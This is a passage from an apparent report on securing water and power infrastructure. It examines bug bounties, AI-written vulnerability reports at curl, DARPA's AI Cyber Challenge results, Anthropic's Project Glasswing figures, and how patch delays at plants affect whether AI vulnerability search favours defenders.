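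AI is making the method less reliable. If both groups use the same model, they'll tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, a common-cause failure among testers. The greater overlap lowers the estimated number of remaining flaws even if the system is no safer. Groups that use different tools give a more trustworthy estimate.

### AI-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

AI has also changed how much work a bounty creates. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, printers and many other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that its bounty had paid just over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each, which is close to the Pentagon's figure.

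During 2025, people began sending curl large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. A false report takes almost no effort to send, but volunteers have to read it carefully in case it's true. Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

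The false reports then nearly disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that 15 to 16 percent of them described real vulnerabilities. That share was at least as high as before the flood of false reports, and higher than in Hack the Pentagon, where about 12 percent of reports counted as valid, though the Pentagon's figure excludes duplicates.

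Better AI tools, rather than the end of the rewards, seem to be the main reason for the improvement. The tools got better over the same months, and in an informal poll by Stenberg, maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same rise in good reports. The growing number of unpaid reports also fits Sridhar and Ng's finding that money is only one of researchers' motives.

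Accurate reports turned out to be a heavier burden than false ones because someone has to fix the flaws they describe. Later in 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg writes that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports received over the previous few months. In *The pressure*, he describes spending almost all his days on the reports and worrying about his teammates. He adds that every vulnerability found in curl in recent years was of low or medium severity, and that the last high-severity one dates from October 2023. The project's most experienced people were therefore spending nearly all their time on real but mostly minor flaws.

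The project therefore closed its reporting form for the whole of July. Stenberg (2026) had announced the break two weeks earlier in *curl summer of bliss*. He feared an avalanche of reports when the form reopened, but only seven arrived in the first week, one of which described a new, low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One quiet month at one project is weak evidence that such breaks are safe. Attackers with the same tools can keep working during a break, and a utility with an exposed pump would want to hear about it that day.

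Other organisers have kept their rewards but restricted who can claim them. After a flood of registrations for its Berlin contest, the Zero Day Initiative limited its October 2026 event to 80 entries and to people who had already earned at least $15,000 from the initiative. It made an exception for up to ten newcomers. The Pentagon has long reserved its more sensitive bounties for vetted researchers. Such rules reduce the work of sorting reports but can exclude talented beginners. One of the people Carter singled out for praise in 2016 was still at high school, and a 17-year-old found 30 flaws in the Air Force's systems the following year.

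A utility can estimate the workload of a bug bounty programme before opening one. If 400 reports arrive in a year and each takes two hours to check, checking them will take 800 hours, or nearly five months of one person's time. At curl's rate, about 60 of those reports would describe real vulnerabilities, which the utility would still have to repair. A large power company could manage this, but a city the size of Braham could not. The city would do better with an unpaid disclosure policy, with a state agency sorting reports for many towns and calling the operator when one concerns a pump.

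## Automated searches for planted and real software flaws

Bug bounty records can't show what share of a system's flaws researchers found, because nobody knows the total. Testers can measure how well a search works by planting a known number of flaws. If they hide 50 in a program and the search finds 40, it has found 80 percent of the planted flaws. Testers can't use this method in a bounty on a live website, because attackers could exploit each planted flaw until someone removed it.

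Planted flaws can also help testers estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a search finds 80 percent of the planted flaws and 20 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are 25 real flaws in total, and five remain. But real flaws are often harder to find, because people who plant flaws tend to choose familiar kinds. Booz Allen's test with planted and genuine flaws suggested this difference in difficulty.

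### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, which also ran the HACMS vehicle tests, held its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that use large language models to find and repair flaws in real C and Java projects. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws.

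DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 percent and 25 percent. Some accounts give lower percentages for the final because DARPA first said that 70 flaws had been planted. The 86 percent combines all the teams' findings, so a utility that used only one of the systems should expect to find a smaller share.

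DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task and notes that bug bounties can cost from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the AI systems look cheaper than they were, because one flaw could count as several tasks for each team. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the results slides, defines a successful task as a proof that a flaw exists, a repair, an assessment of a report or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, planted and real, excluding salaries. The Pentagon's first bounty cost about $1,090 per flaw, though its researchers did not have to write repairs.

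Of the 72 flaws, 18 were real rather than planted, with six in C code and 12 in Java. The project's maintainers had independently found one of the six C flaws. The teams also wrote 11 repairs for real flaws, all in Java according to the slides. The lack of repairs for real C flaws is a weakness for infrastructure, because much of the software in PLCs and other small devices is in C.

If the teams had also found 86 percent of the real flaws, the 18 they found would imply a total of only 21 in 54 million lines. That is too low to believe, since the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with about 185,000 lines of C, confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in it between January and November 2026. The systems almost certainly missed most of the real flaws, so the 86 percent is useful for comparing them with the semifinalists but is a poor guide to how much of a real program's risk they would remove.

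The targets resembled the software on a utility's servers more than the software in its pump controllers. They included systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux computers. DARPA's account mentions no PLC or SCADA product. The teams also had the source code, which makers of control equipment rarely publish.

After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software in everyday use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 products.

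### How these systems confirm a flaw

A language model that only reads code can easily report a flaw that doesn't exist, as curl's volunteers discovered in 2025. Better systems therefore test a suspected flaw by running a private copy of the program with an input that should trigger it, while a monitoring tool records whether the program crashes or uses memory that it shouldn't. After writing a repair, the system runs the same input again to check that the flaw is gone, then runs the program's ordinary tests to check that everything else still works.

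Automated search works very well for memory errors, which leave an obvious trace. It is less useful when a program runs without errors but does something it shouldn't, such as showing a customer a stranger's bill, because the search system first needs rules for who is allowed to see what. A crash also doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice. People usually make that judgement, which takes much longer than the search.

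### Project Glasswing

The largest published search of real code began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search their own software for flaws. POWER Magazine's *Project Glasswing* describes one early find, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use. Anthropic says maintainers have patched the flaws it named at the launch.

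Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) claims that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders cannot check this total because the partners have not published a list. The figure for Firefox is firmer, since Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing the model. That is more than the 190 flaws that Mozilla had paid outsiders for over three years, according to the 2013 study of browser bounties, although the two counts may include different severities.

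Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes the results. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms judged valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

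Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without a check by the outside firms, often because the maintainers had asked for all the findings.

The firms judged 94 percent of the candidates they reviewed to be valid, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. By the May update, reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 percent were real but only 62.4 percent deserved a high or critical rating, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real ones.

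### What maintainers and critics found

Maintainers can be much stricter than the reviewers. The first Mythos scan of curl claimed five vulnerabilities, and the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. In November, curl received 45 more claims from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the verdicts:

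| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report proposed a "repair" that would have created the vulnerability it described. Still, 41 of the 45 reports, or 91 percent, described a real problem, close to the outside firms' 94 percent. Only 11 percent described a vulnerability by the maintainers' standard, but the severity ratings from Anthropic's model were not much too high, with 44 findings rated low and one medium. curl is also an unusually well-searched program, and its maintainers had recently raised their threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. An industrial product that nobody has searched before could easily contain worse flaws.

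In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic had withheld the details and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws in open-source software, but not of the partners' 10,000 flaws. It also publishes digital fingerprints of many findings before disclosing them, so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't rewritten them.

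The security vendor VulnCheck makes a different criticism in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities and found that attackers had used only two, or about 0.5 percent. This is weak evidence that the search was pointless. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), about 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026, or 0.2 percent, are on CISA's list of those that attackers have used. VulnCheck and CISA use different criteria, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the flaws credited to Anthropic attract attackers less than others do. A flaw that maintainers repair before attackers find it also never appears on either list.

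### Programmes for power, water and OT

In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power and water. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people, but gives no results by sector. In August the company offered more defenders access to a newer model and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

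A programme aimed more directly at OT followed in October. It combines Claude models, Anthropic's engineers and its threat research with the expertise of security companies (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). Eleven firms are taking part in the OT work (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The programme could help utilities that have no security staff, but it is too new to have a track record.

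At least one flaw on Anthropic's public list clearly concerns OT. It is a high-severity memory error in open62541, a free library for OPC UA, the data-exchange standard that contestants attacked in Miami. How serious the flaw is for a plant depends on which product contains the library and what that product controls. Neither Anthropic nor DARPA has published a count of flaws that are serious for plants.

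### From a repair to a repaired plant

The 629 patched flaws are those that maintainers have fixed in their own code, and Anthropic notes that users may not have installed the fixes. For a flaw in a library like open62541, installation takes several more steps:

1. The library's maintainers release a corrected version.
2. Every manufacturer that built the library into a product releases its own update.
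3. The utility finds out that it owns one of these products.
4. An engineer tests the update on a spare device.
5. The plant waits for an outage in which staff can install it.

AI has greatly sped up the search but not most of these steps. The systems in DARPA's final submitted repairs in 45 minutes on average, whereas Anthropic reports that a high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers have asked the company to slow down. Checking the findings is also slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes Anthropic's October statement that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Models can write repairs, but Stenberg found that most of those proposed for curl still needed human work.

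Volunteers who handle vulnerability reports also need rest. The group that does this for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work from September 17 to October 6, 2026. It still published a record 34 vulnerabilities that month, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026).

The usual rules for publishing flaws suit office software better than OT. Researchers normally publish details 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a repair if one appears sooner. Anthropic follows this convention. A plant that installs updates only during a yearly outage will wait six months on average to install a repair, so the details may be public for more than four months while it still runs the old version. Attackers can discover the flaw even earlier by comparing the repaired code with the original.

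A flaw in OpenSSH, software for logging in to computers remotely, shows how little time there can be to install a repair. Hackaday reports that attackers were already using the flaw when CISA added it to its list on November 9, 2026, and that CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the repair. Few utilities could update equipment across a plant that quickly. The flaw affects certain small Linux systems, and the researcher who found it recommended checking some of the toolkits that manufacturers use to build software for small devices.

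A manufacturer will not fix flaws in a device it no longer supports. Searching for them can still be useful if the owner responds by moving the device behind a gateway or replacing it sooner. Otherwise, the search only adds to what attackers might learn.

### Whether search favours defenders

Anthropic hopes that AI search will give defenders a permanent advantage. Defenders do have some advantages already. A manufacturer can search its own source code before selling the product, and plants don't have to shut down to fix a flaw removed at that stage. One repair also protects every customer who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each plant separately.

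Large software companies have shown that they can repair flaws at this new scale. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday. Attackers were known to be using one of the nearly 1,100 flaws it fixed in November. Serious flaws in a well-maintained program may begin to run out, which would explain why repeated AI searches of curl now find only minor ones.

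However, attackers can run the same searches. The OpenSSH team has seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently, so a criminal could find the same flaw too. AI can also help attackers exploit a flaw once they have found it. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports this for PLCs that water utilities use.

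The outcome depends largely on how long each flaw stays unfixed. Suppose, with hypothetical rates, that attackers have a 5 percent chance each month of independently finding a particular flaw, and AI raises this to 20 percent. In either case, the longer the flaw stays unfixed, the more likely attackers are to find it.

| Time until the plant installs the repair | Chance attackers find the flaw first, at 5% a month | At 20% a month |
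|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 20% |
| 6 months | 26% | 74% |
| 12 months | 46% | 93% |
| 5 years | 95% | Almost 100% |

An organisation that used to install patches after six months would have to install them in about six weeks to keep its risk at 26 percent. A company that runs a website can manage that, but the risk for a water plant that can only install patches during one outage a year would rise from 46 to 93 percent, even if defenders had found the flaw on the first day.

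The evidence therefore moderately supports the claim for software that someone maintains and that updates quickly, such as browsers and office computers. This helps utilities too, because intruders usually come through the office network. For old OT equipment, the claim is unproven and may well be wrong for some years. Utilities can narrow the gap by protecting devices they can't update, and by asking for support periods and update times when they buy new ones. They can also start by fixing the vulnerabilities that CISA lists as having been used by attackers, instead of installing thousands of updates in the order they arrive.

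### Flaws outside the code

Code search would have done little against the water attacks of July 2026, because source code doesn't show an unlisted cellular modem. The flaw was in how someone had connected the PLCs, which may have worked exactly as their programmers intended.

Default passwords are a partial exception. If a manufacturer has written a fixed password into a device's software, a search may well find it. But to find out whether a utility changed the password after installation, someone has to inspect the plant or try to log in, because the current password is part of each device's settings.

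The two software faults in the earlier case reports suit code search much better. A model that read the 911 routing program might have detected that the call counter had a maximum and checked what happened when the count reached it. It might also have found the timing error behind the stalled alarms of 2003. Unlike a machine-checked proof, a search that finds nothing does not guarantee that the fault is absent.

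Automated searches also cannot detect a neural network's wrong decisions, because the network can make them while its code runs correctly. When the network that CERN tested for its cooling towers chose a forbidden fan speed, a search would have found no faulty line of code and no crash.
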